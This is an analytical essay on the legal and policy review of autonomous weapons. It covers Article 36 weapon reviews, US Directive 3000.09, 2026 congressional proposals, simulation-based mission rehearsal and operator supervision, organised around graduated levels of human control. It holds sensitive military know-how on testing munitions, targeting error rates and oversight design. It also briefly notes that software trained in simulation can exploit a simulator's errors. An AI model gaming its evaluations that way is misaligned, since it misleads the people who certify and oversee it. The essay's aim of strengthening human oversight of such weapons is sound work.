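1. Does a treaty that binds the state ban or restrict this kind of weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons and blinding lasers?
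2. Does the weapon by its nature cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, or is it indiscriminate?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?
5. Could troops use it as planned and still comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions?

Reviewers judge the use the state expects and don't have to consider every possible misuse. A soldier could shoot prisoners with a rifle, but that doesn't make the rifle unlawful.

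The evidence normally includes a technical description, the intended targets and missions, test results, medical findings about the wounds the weapon causes, and the planned training and doctrine. Lawyers can't assess all of this alone, so the ICRC's guide recommends that they work with engineers, doctors and military staff.

### Approving a weapon for some uses only

The words "in some or all circumstances" let reviewers approve a weapon for some uses only. If they find that other uses would be unlawful, they can write restrictions into the weapon's design, the rules of engagement or the training. Under a graduated scheme, reviewers can also use this power to set the minimum level of human control for each approved use. Mission planners could then require more control than the minimum, but never less.

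Suppose reviewers receive the following test results for a munition that attacks armoured vehicles. The levels come from ICRAC's scale, and the results and decisions are illustrative.

| Proposed use | Test evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles in open country, by day | 12 of 2,000 civilian vehicles wrongly selected | Approve; level 4 is the loosest allowed |
| Armoured vehicles in open country, by night | 0 of 150 civilian vehicles wrongly selected | Approve; level 3 is the loosest allowed |
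| Armoured vehicles in a town | None | Approve at level 1 only |
| Soldiers | None | Refuse |

Although the night results look better than the daytime results, they are weaker evidence of reliability. With 95 per cent confidence, the daytime trials rule out an error rate above about 1 per cent, while the night trials rule out only a rate above about 2 per cent. The reviewers could loosen the night-time condition after more trials.

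At level 1, the army could still use the munition in the town, but the software would not choose what to hit, so the munition would in effect be a guided missile.

A reviewer reaches these levels by asking what a human must do for the attack to comply with IHL, given how often the weapon errs. The law doesn't prescribe the levels. Officials may then add stricter conditions for policy reasons, and a state that wants a fixed minimum could instruct its reviewers never to approve anything looser than level 2.

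Conditions on a weapon's use protect civilians only if the unit knows about them and can follow them. A limit to open country is easy to enforce if engineers program the permitted area into the weapon. A limit to places with few civilians is much harder to enforce, because a tired crew has to judge it with incomplete information. Reviewers should therefore have troops try out the conditions in an exercise before approving the weapon, and refuse any use that depends on a condition the troops can't follow.

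### Why autonomy strains the review

Someone reviewing a rifle must check that it shoots accurately and does not cause an unlawful kind of wound, but can leave distinction and proportionality largely to the soldier who will fire it. With an autonomous munition, software takes over part of the soldier's task by determining whether an object matches the target description. Reviewers must therefore also examine how reliably the software does this.

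For autonomous weapons, the broader reading of Article 36 is more convincing. Under it, reviewers examine the weapon's expected use as well as whether it is unlawful by its nature. Some lawyers think a review should decide only whether the weapon is unlawful by its nature, and that commanders should apply the rules on attacks later. The munition would easily pass this narrower review, since there are deserts where anyone could use it lawfully. But a commander told only that the munition is lawful would not know how often it mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier.

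Matching human oversight to tested reliability and operating environment makes the review dependent on test data. Reviewers need separate error rates for each type of target and environment, not just an overall accuracy figure, and they need to know the number and variety of trials behind those rates.

Article 36 applies from the study of a weapon onwards, before there is anything to test, so states can review in stages. In an early review, lawyers can reject an unlawful concept and tell testers what to measure, such as how the software treats ambulances. In a later review, they can examine the results. If lawyers are involved only after testing, the tests may not have measured what determines whether the weapon is lawful.

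When a state buys a weapon from abroad, the seller may refuse to hand over its training data or a full list of failures, and may have tested the weapon in a different landscape. The buyer then has to run its own trials or approve a narrower range of uses. Many importing states have neither the test ranges nor the specialists to run trials, so they will be tempted to accept the seller's claims untested.

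International humanitarian law doesn't set a maximum error rate. Soldiers also attack the wrong targets, and a weapon isn't automatically unlawful because it sometimes does. Some lawyers would compare the weapon with a competent soldier doing the same task. This is useful but requires data on soldiers' errors in the same conditions, which armies seldom have. Comparing average error rates also wouldn't account for a soldier's ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help.

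Sometimes no amount of data is enough, because nobody understands why the software behaves as it does. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under existing law, reviewers who can't foresee how a weapon will behave in a town can't determine whether its use there would be lawful, so they have no basis for approving that use.

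### When a modification needs a new review

A modified weapon can be new for the purposes of Article 36 even if it looks the same. Suppose a pilot has to approve each attack by a munition, and a software update removes that step. The airframe, sensor and warhead are unchanged, but the earlier legal review relied on the pilot to verify targets, so the state has to review the munition again. It would also have to do so if the update added people to the list of targets or prepared the weapon for use in cities.

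Repeating the whole review after every update would be impractical for a weapon that gets new software each month. If engineers fix how the weapon reports its battery level and can show that the targeting software is unaffected, they need to rerun the safety tests, but the lawyers have little to reconsider. The lawyers have more to reconsider when engineers retrain the image-recognition software, because retraining can change which objects the weapon attacks.

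Reviewers can reduce the work by stating in the original approval which changes would invalidate it. For the munition above, they might require each retrained version to show an error rate below 1 per cent on civilian vehicles in daylight. A retest with two errors in 600 vehicles would not meet this requirement, because the true rate could still be slightly above 1 per cent. Two errors in 700 vehicles would meet it, provided the testers had chosen that sample size before the retest began.

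Software that keeps learning after deployment doesn't fit pre-fielding review, because the weapon may come to behave differently from the version reviewers approved. The simplest solution is to switch off learning in the field and treat each newly trained version as a modification.

If a network can combine sensors, computers and launchers differently in each attack, as Sari describes, reviewers who approve the parts separately may never examine the combination that selects a target. They should approve specific combinations and treat a new sensor that supplies targeting data as a change to the weapon.

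### How many states hold reviews

No official register shows which states carry out Article 36 reviews. Researchers generally estimate that around 20 of the more than 170 states with this duty have a known formal procedure. The true figure may be higher, because some states review weapons informally or without announcing it. But most states probably have no regular procedure, although they reaffirmed the duty in 2019 in a set of UN principles on autonomous weapons.

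States that do hold reviews publish few of the results. Article 36 doesn't require publication, and publishing a full review of an autonomous weapon would show an enemy how to defeat it. A state whose munition fails at night or against snow-covered nets has good reason to keep that secret.

Secrecy weakens graduated oversight, though, because outsiders can't tell whether a state refused any uses, or whether it called a weapon lawful after testing it on 30 vehicles. Neighbouring states also can't rely on one another's approvals. A government could safely publish its review procedure, the number of weapons it approved, restricted or rejected each year, and the kinds of conditions it imposed. An independent official with the right clearance could check what stays secret.

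### Which weapons need senior approval in the United States

US policy adds a second review through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which requires senior officials to approve the more contentious weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

An official applying the directive first checks whether it covers the system. The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles. Software that recommends targets to a human planner isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't need the senior review either.

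The official then asks whether the weapon has any mode in which it can select and attack targets without further human input. If not, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review. It must attack only the targets or groups of targets that its operator selected, even if it loses its communications link.

Some weapons that do have such a mode are also exempt:

- A supervised weapon may defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as it fires only at objects.
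- A supervised weapon may defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects. The department added this exemption in 2023.
- An autonomous weapon may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

All other autonomous weapons need senior approval. A ship's missile-defence gun would be exempt, but a munition that searches a town for armoured vehicles would need approval, as would a sentry gun that fires at people.

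These exemptions resemble Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules because they depend on the type of target, the purpose and the presence of a supervisor. They depend less on location. A ship's gun is exempt both on the open sea and in a busy strait, so the navy has to use its own orders to account for the difference.

The boundary of the semi-autonomous class could also cause trouble. When a pilot aims a munition at 12 tanks they have seen, a human has selected the target group. If the pilot has seen only a valley that probably contains tanks, the software does much more of the selecting. A programme office that wants to avoid senior review may still call the valley's contents a "specific target group", so reviewers should ask what the operator knew about the group before launch.

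### What programmes must show

The directive requires approval at two points. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

At the earlier point, those officials examine the design and the plans. The programme must show that:

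- the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment;
- the weapon will finish its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match their intentions, and will otherwise stop or seek further instructions;
- safety features and protection against tampering and hacking will keep failures rare and limit their consequences;
- the planned tests will establish reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures;
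- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before the weapon is fielded, the programme must provide evidence rather than plans. Tests must have assessed how the weapon performs in realistic conditions. Operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and follow clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. Training and doctrine must explain what the weapon can and cannot do, and lawyers must have completed their review. Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's ethical principles for AI.

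The directive requires a higher standard of testing when an unintended attack could have worse consequences. This is sensible, but the directive doesn't specify how many trials are needed, so a programme manager could read it as requiring 300 or 30,000.

The directive requires fresh approval for a variant of an approved weapon if it differs so much that it fundamentally changes the risks. These include differences in its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment and the countermeasures it is likely to meet. The directive also requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. Its list of changes would be a good starting point for any state deciding when to repeat an Article 36 review.

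In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal one. The pressure for a waiver will be greatest in wartime, when a new weapon has had the least testing. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI measures in the US defence law for fiscal 2026. Officials could keep some safeguards by limiting a waiver to one theatre and one software version, and by requiring a human to approve each attack until the missing evidence is available.

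### What "appropriate levels" means

The directive leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said this was deliberate because the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. On this view, people exercise judgment mainly by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not control it by hand.

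That explanation accepts the main premise of graduated oversight but provides no scale. Two officials could agree that control should depend on the setting and still disagree about whether a munition over a town needs a supervisor. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

A weapon that operates at level 5 could pass the senior review. Supporters of the directive would reply that its approvers include senior civilian and military officials, who can demand more supervision when the risks warrant it. This flexibility is useful for a deep-water mine-like weapon or an unforeseen future system. But an outsider can't check whether the officials apply the same standard to each weapon, and a later administration could approve weapons that an earlier one would have refused, without changing the policy.

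The department could keep the flexible wording and still make each decision checkable by recording what "appropriate" means for each use of every approved weapon. For example, it might require a pilot to select the target over towns but accept a supervisor with a working abort command at sea.

### The overdue revision of the directive

President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum's purpose as speeding up national security agencies' adoption of AI. The memorandum orders the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy and places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

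The memorandum allowed 90 days for the update, until 3 September. No revised directive was public in late September, and none seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy. The Pentagon may have prepared new rules that it has not released.

It is therefore too early to say what the revision changes. The emphasis on faster adoption suggests shorter approval procedures, but that is a guess. Tan argues for an update of the definitions rather than an overhaul, but small changes of wording could have large effects. If the new version classed more weapons as semi-autonomous, those weapons would not need senior review, even if their design stayed the same. The definitions and exemptions are the first things to compare between the two versions, followed by who approves a weapon and what they may waive.

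### The Senate committee's proposals

Congress may put its own requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included them in its June 2026 draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on policy for autonomous weapons and another on human oversight of the use of force.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's existing review process into law and require covered systems to have certain features. They would have to:

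- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets.

The draft also sets criteria for verification and testing, and gives the Pentagon's test office a role in checking the results. The administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft prohibits using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

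These features would make "appropriate levels" more concrete, because an inspector can check whether a munition has an abort command or stores the image that led it to attack. Reviewers of a modified weapon could also use the records to see what the previous version had mistaken for a target.

But some weapons could not easily meet the requirement for a means of intervention. An anti-radar munition beyond radio range can carry a timer that disables it, but nobody can take manual control of it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to exclude such weapons, require a data link, or accept limits set before launch as a form of intervention. Requiring that a weapon allow supervision also doesn't ensure that anyone supervises it.

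The Senate Armed Services Committee largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The draft follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The reach of any such law would depend on its definitions. Another Senate bill from 2026, S. 4697, covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Because of the word "or", it might cover a drone that recognises vehicles by itself but fires only when a pilot approves. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can both select and engage targets without further human involvement.

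### The House subcommittee's categories

A House subcommittee took a different approach in May 2026. Its text, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The revised policies would have to sort systems into categories by factors such as mission, degree of autonomy, the human's role and the consequences of use. Each category would have its own requirements for approval, validation, oversight and use.

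The text also provides for conditional or temporary use, with measures to reduce the risk. The Pentagon would have to set timetables for re-examining approved systems and their approved uses. It would also need procedures for rapidly fielding a system after a material change to its software, model, data or operating context.

This would extend the policy beyond weapons to AI that recommends targets or materially influences decisions to use force. That would improve considerably on the directive, because an operator who accepts every recommendation may exercise no more judgment than the user of an autonomous weapon.

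Until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would report to the defence committees of Congress at least twice a year on which systems and uses had been "approved, restricted, suspended, or subject to additional review". Lawmakers could see from these reports whether reviewers were imposing conditions in practice, but the text doesn't require the Pentagon to publish them.

The drafters were clearly worried about slowing the military down. They want requirements that are "operationally responsive" and "combat-effective", and they would let existing programmes continue during the revision. Rapid approval is reasonable for a small correction that engineers have tested well. But using the same fast procedure for a munition moving from the desert to a city would defeat the purpose of the Pentagon's re-review.

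### Whether the proposals become law

The Senate committee's bill stalled in July when a vote to begin debating it failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July.

On 8 December, the committee's leaders released a negotiated text that draws on both bills (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The House published its text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers still had differences to settle. There was no final law at that point, so the autonomy provisions in the earlier drafts were not binding. Anyone relying on them should check the enacted text, because negotiators can rewrite or drop a committee's provisions without a separate vote.

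The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on requirements for the operational autonomy of unmanned surface vessels.

### A level of control or a yes or no

In principle, an Article 36 review can require different levels of human control for different uses, since it can reach a separate conclusion for each target, place and human role. Reviewers are not obliged to be this specific. Many governments would accept a two-line finding that a munition is lawful "when used in accordance with IHL", which leaves the commander to work out which uses are lawful.

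The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is closer to a yes-or-no decision. The directive exempts some supervised uses from the review and calls for better testing where a failure would do more harm, but the review's formal result is permission to develop or field a weapon. The approvers can attach conditions, but they have no common scale for expressing them.

Of the two proposals in Congress, the Senate committee's is closer to a fixed minimum, because it requires the same basic features in every covered system. The House text is closer to graduated oversight. It requires testing in proportion to the risk, but doesn't name tested reliability as a factor for sorting systems. Two munitions with the same mission and level of autonomy could therefore fall into the same category even if one made ten times as many errors. The list of factors is open-ended, so the Pentagon could correct this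 by adding reliability.

A state can make either kind of review part of a graduated scheme by changing what the approval contains. The approval should name the software version, the permitted targets and environments, the loosest level of control allowed for each, and the date it expires. The default level applies to any use the approval does not list.

Attaching conditions to an approval can make it too easy to approve a bad weapon. Reviewers who know the military has already spent billions may prefer a long list of restrictions to a refusal, even if the restrictions are no more dependable than the fences around minefields. If a weapon is acceptable only when civilians stay away, the radio link never fails and the enemy uses no decoys, its approval should count as a refusal for any war in which those conditions are unlikely to hold.

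## Rehearsing the mission in simulation

Weapon reviewers approve a munition for a kind of use, such as attacking armoured vehicles in open country by day, but the unit that launches it plans to use it at a specific place and time. In a mission rehearsal, planners simulate that mission many times before launch so they can see how the weapon is likely to behave and change the plan if necessary.

### The rehearsal procedure

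A rehearsal has six steps:

1. Decide what counts as a wrongful engagement, and which results would lead to cancelling the mission.
2. Load the terrain, the forces and civilians expected there, and the weapon's actual software, in the version and with the settings that will fly.
3. Run the mission many times, varying whatever is uncertain, such as traffic, weather, jamming, decoys and the exact launch time.
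4. Replay every bad outcome to find its cause. Include near misses, such as a run in which the munition dived at a bus and broke off late.
5. Narrow the use limits, raise the level of control or cancel the mission.
6. Rehearse the changed plan under fresh conditions and give the commander the results.

In a hypothetical mission, a munition is to attack one armoured vehicle in a depot's walled yard, which also holds 12 supply trucks and has a public road outside. Suppose 31 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a wrongful engagement. In three of them, the munition attacks a supply truck, about as often as its tested error rates predict. In the other 28, jamming blocks satellite navigation, and the munition drifts over the wall and attacks a vehicle on the road. Error rates alone would not have revealed the drift problem, because it depends on the wind, the jamming and the position of the wall.

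The planners set the munition to disable itself when it loses track of its position, and they postpone the launch until the trucks have left. They then run the new plan 1,000 times and see no wrongful engagements. These runs need fresh conditions, because otherwise the planners could keep adjusting the limits until the original 1,000 runs showed none.

Planners also need to keep two sets of simulation runs separate. The first set is for finding faults and should contain many hard cases, such as heavy jamming at dusk. The second is for estimating how often the mission would go wrong, so each condition needs to appear about as often as planners expect to meet it.

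### Rehearsal, testing and training

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish describe how a NATO research group divides the life of a military AI system into stages. The group puts testing in one stage, and training, rehearsal and mission planning in a later one.

Development testing estimates how reliably a weapon performs a task across the conditions in which troops might use it, so its results apply to many missions. Crew training teaches people to operate the weapon, often in invented scenarios. A rehearsal examines one plan, and its results apply only to that plan.

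One simulator can serve all three purposes, so they are easy to confuse. A crew's success in 50 training scenarios does not show that the munition will stay inside the depot's walls. No one should add 1,000 clean rehearsal runs to the munition's test record either, because the planners chose the place and the limits to make failure unlikely.

### What 1,000 clean runs show

If 1,000 simulated runs produce no wrongful engagement, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, by the same formula they use to count trials. A plan that led to a wrongful engagement in an average of one mission per 1,000 would still have a 37 per cent chance of producing 1,000 clean runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls such a clean result "false certification".

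The 0.3 per cent applies only to the simulated world. Suppose that on 5 per cent of days a civilian fuel lorry delivers to the depot, and the planners do not know this. Suppose also that the munition's software is bad at recognising this type of lorry, and would attack it on 40 per cent of those days. The lorry adds 5% × 40%, or 2 percentage points, to the real rate of wrongful engagements:

| Clean runs | Highest rate consistent with the runs, in the simulated world | The same, with the lorry included |
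|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 2.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 2.003% |

Running the simulation more times reduces sampling error, the uncertainty from seeing only some of the possible outcomes, but does not correct errors in the model. A commander who hears "100,000 runs without a mistake" will probably feel much safer than one who hears "1,000 runs", although the real risk is almost the same.

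### How to validate a simulation

To validate a simulation is to check that it matches reality closely enough for its purpose. The most direct way is to fly a real trial, recreate it in the simulator and compare the two results. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to correct the simulated figure:

estimated real rate = rate in simulated runs + average of (real result − simulated result) across the pairs

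Suppose testers have 60 range flights of the munition and recreate each one in simulation. The real munition selected a wrong object in three flights, and the simulated munition never did. The average difference is 3/60, so the estimate for those conditions rises from zero to 5 per cent. With so few flights, the real rate could be as high as about 12 per cent, and running more simulations would not reduce that uncertainty.

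Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 paired trials at a time. In one experiment, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding simulated trials reduced the number of real trials needed for the same certainty by about a quarter. In another, the correlation was close to zero, and adding simulated trials did not reduce the number. A simulation that never shows a failure is also unhelpful, because its results can't be used to predict which real trials will fail.

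*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends the idea to many simulators. Before each real trial, the method uses the simulated results to bet on the outcome. It adjusts how much it relies on each simulator as real results come in, and the accumulated winnings determine how tight its guarantee can be.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces differences between simulation and reality to physics, sensors, motors and the design of the system as a whole. Simulated people are especially unrealistic because programmers usually give them fixed patterns of movement and a few basic reactions. Real civilians may run towards an explosion to help, or drive the wrong way down a street to escape it.

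Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that software trained in a simulator can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. A military that rehearses missions in the simulator its contractor used for training would repeat the contractor's mistakes. The military should use a simulator that a different team built, or at least compare the two simulators.

### How large the gap can be

Recent experiments with robot arms give some idea of the gap between simulated and real performance. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five control programs on the same 45 table layouts in simulation and on a real arm. The simulation ranked the programs correctly but overstated every success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One program succeeded in 56 per cent of simulated attempts and 24 per cent of real ones. Much of the trouble on one task arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated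 one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place.

Other simulations underestimate real performance. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one program succeeded at a dish-stacking task every time in reality but only 34 per cent of the time in simulation. Planners therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as doubling every simulated error rate.

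In all three cases the simulation still ranked the programs correctly. This suggests that rehearsal is better at comparing two plans than at predicting how often either will fail. But even rankings do not always carry over to reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that SIMPLER, a well-known robot simulator, was first reported to agree strongly with reality, but Hickok cites a later study that compared it with new real trials and found weak agreement. Building the simulation carefully also helps. For one two-armed robot, *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a careful reconstruction cut the average error from 17.5 points to 7.0.

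None of these experiments involved a weapon, an enemy or a crowd. A unit also cannot fly practice runs over the enemy's depot, so it can never fully validate the simulation it most needs. It can validate parts of that simulation, for example by flying the munition unarmed over one of its own depots, with similar vehicles and deliberate jamming.

### The X-62A flights

In the best-known military example, AI programs that had learned to dogfight in simulation flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022 with a safety pilot on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the manager of this Pentagon research programme reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and says such differences are to be expected.

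Correcting such differences took a lot of work. Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Shield AI, one of the contractors, lists among its main lessons in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". Its engineers could revise the software between flights, but a unit that launches a single-use munition cannot fly it again to apply what it learned.

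Those early flights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot, notes that the X-62A work did not include real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

Later flights have filled some of these gaps. In late 2025 the aircraft flew with AI that evades missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes training on billions of simulated missions, followed by more than 100 test points in the air, and claims "robust sim-to-real transfer". But the missile warning was simulated (Defense One, 2026), so the flights mainly tested whether the aircraft manoeuvred as it had in simulation.

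In April 2026 the AI used a real infrared sensor to intercept a real target, a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. A parallel programme tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

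This is good evidence that flying skills learned in simulation can work in the air. It is much weaker evidence about targeting, because the AI did not have to distinguish a military aircraft from a civilian one. Lockheed Martin also has not published a comparison of success rates in flight with the rates its simulations predicted, which a planner would need.

### Moving human judgement ahead of launch

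If a weapon will fly out of radio range or react in a fraction of a second, a rehearsal may be a person's last chance to see what the weapon would do and object. Boardman and McNeish conclude that when live supervision is impossible, people may be able to exercise control only in advance or indirectly.

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, develops this idea in *Meaningful Human Command*, a book chapter separate from the 2026 paper of the same name. Devitt would use simulation to change the speed of events. Planners could slow down a defence against cyberattacks until people can follow each decision. They could speed up a weeks-long undersea patrol so that its few important moments come close enough together to hold a person's attention.

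Rehearsal is real oversight if people can change or cancel the plan because of what they see. But a commander is judging a simulated attack, and the actual attack may differ in the detail that matters most. A munition that attacks while out of contact with its users is therefore still at level 5 on ICRAC's scale, however often they have rehearsed the mission.

Under a graduated scheme, planners should use a rehearsal only to tighten human control, never to loosen it. A failure in simulation gives them something specific to investigate, whereas a clean result may only mean that the simulation left something out. This rule will block some missions that would have gone well, because some simulations are too pessimistic. If planners suspect this, they can try to reproduce the failure in a real trial.

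### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes recording the commander's decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. In both, a person decides beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure, what others should do later.

A team would prepare the directive by working through scenarios in simulation. It would include the commander, lawyers, and experts in simulation, decision-making, the technology and military operations. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, leaving the details to each state. The right-hand column shows what they might contain for the depot mission:

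| Content | Depot mission |
|---|---|
| Description of the weapon | One warhead; loses its position under jamming |
| Conditions in which it can operate | Daylight, no fog, no trucks in the yard |
| Authorised missions and limits | One attack, on an armoured vehicle inside the wall |
| Legal and other rules | Rules of engagement; conditions from the weapon review |
| Commander's goals and attitude to risk | Lose the munition rather than endanger the road |
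| Who is responsible for what | Maker: the self-disabling function; commander: the launch |
| Safety procedures | Disable on loss of position |
| Handling of a damaged weapon | Which team finds and clears an unexploded warhead |
| Records | Position, images and reason for attacking |

The fifth row is the most distinctive because human subordinates can often work out what their commander would want in an unexpected situation, but software needs the answer in advance. Devitt therefore expects orders for autonomous systems to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options spelled out. They should also cover inaction. For example, the commander has to decide beforehand whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a boat in distress should help and reveal its position.

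A graduated scheme should add three entries to Devitt's list: the software version, when the approval expires, and the rehearsal results together with the simulation's known faults. Without the third entry, a reviewer could not tell whether the commander knowingly accepted a danger or was unaware of it.

Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. Devitt doesn't argue that directives make every autonomous weapon acceptable.

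### What the commander must understand

Devitt applies the medical standard of informed consent to commanders and sets three conditions for holding them responsible. They must decide freely, without coercion, manipulation or automation bias. They must know the relevant facts about the particular mission, so a briefing that omits the simulation runs that went badly would undermine their approval. And they must be capable of the task, which includes reasoning about hypothetical situations and probabilities, and knowing how the weapon makes its choices and what makes it stop.

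For the depot mission, the commander should be able to explain why the munition crossed the wall in 28 runs, what the planners changed, and which parts of the simulation nobody has checked against reality. The commander also needs to understand what the weapon's reports mean. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the image fits the software's model and may be worthless in fog or against a cardboard decoy.

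Devitt also wants commanders to see the range and distribution of possible outcomes, because two plans with the same average harm can have very different worst cases.

Staff can easily check the commander's understanding by pausing several simulated runs just before the munition acts and asking the commander what it will do next. A commander who often guesses wrong isn't ready to approve the mission. Some runs should include poor information. Devitt describes an add-on to a military wargame that delays messages, corrupts data and introduces sensor errors, although the add-on's developers still had work to do before they could validate it.

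### Old intelligence

A rehearsal starts from a picture of the target area that is already out of date. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that something important changes, such as a family taking shelter in the depot, the chance that the picture is wrong reaches 34 per cent after eight hours.

In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt, writing as Conroy (2024), calls for detailed digital models of the civilian environment that update in real time, and expects them to require serious investment. Even a rich military would have trouble keeping such a model accurate, because sensors that can count vehicles on a road can't easily show who has moved into a basement.

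A simpler safeguard is a short list of the assumptions the rehearsal depended on. For the depot, the assumptions would be that the trucks have gone, traffic is normal and the wall is intact. Someone checks the list against fresh information just before launch, and the approval lapses if an assumption has failed or nobody can check it. Boardman and McNeish warn that reassessing control quickly during an operation will be difficult, but consider it necessary.

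### When there is too little time

A proper rehearsal can be slow. If the weapon's software has to run at normal speed on the weapon's own computer, 1,000 runs of a 20-minute mission take more than 33 hours on ten computers. Replaying 31 bad outcomes at ten minutes each adds about five hours.

A staff under pressure will be tempted to reuse last week's traffic data, cut the number of runs to 50 and give the commander a one-page summary. Even in simulation, 50 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. The commander's signature would then be what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal" control, in which a person formally takes part but lacks the time, understanding or power to influence the outcome.

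Advance planning for autonomous weapons may run into the same problems as it does in medicine. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations are detailed enough to cover every way an illness might develop. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to the few functions for which planning is possible. That works for a munition confined to a walled yard, but much less well for one that searches a town.

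Militaries could save time by building a library of past directives and updating them, as Devitt suggests. A ship's crew could rehearse common missile attacks in port, for example, and adapt the directive at sea. But staff might copy an old directive without checking whether it fits the new mission.

Inspectors can look for signs that rehearsal has become a formality. If a headquarters has approved its last 40 rehearsed missions without changing any of them, its planners may be exceptionally good, or nobody may be reviewing the results. When there is no time for a proper rehearsal, the unit should record that it did not hold one and use the scheme's default level of control.

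## Supervising the weapon during the operation

After launch, the level of control depends on a particular operator, who may be tired or watching several weapons at once. An operator with a formal veto may have too little information or time to use it. Someone has to check that the operator can supervise the weapon before a commander relies on that supervision.

### What the operator needs at each level

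The operator's needs differ across the five levels of ICRAC's scale:

| Level | Information | Time | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: deliberates before any attack | A live view of the target area, including changes since planning | As long as the decision takes | No attack |
| 2: chooses from proposed targets | The same, for each proposed target | Enough to compare them | No attack |
| 3: approves each attack | The evidence for the proposal, ideally with a second source | Enough to check each proposal | No attack |
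| 4: can veto an attack | What the weapon is about to attack, and when the veto expires | Enough to notice, check and stop the attack | The weapon must hold fire |
| 5: plays no part | Everything relevant, before launch | None during the attack | Nothing changes |

At levels 1 to 4, the operator also needs the authority to refuse or stop an attack without asking a superior. Operators will rarely use this authority when in doubt if they expect to be punished for stopping an attack that turns out to be valid.

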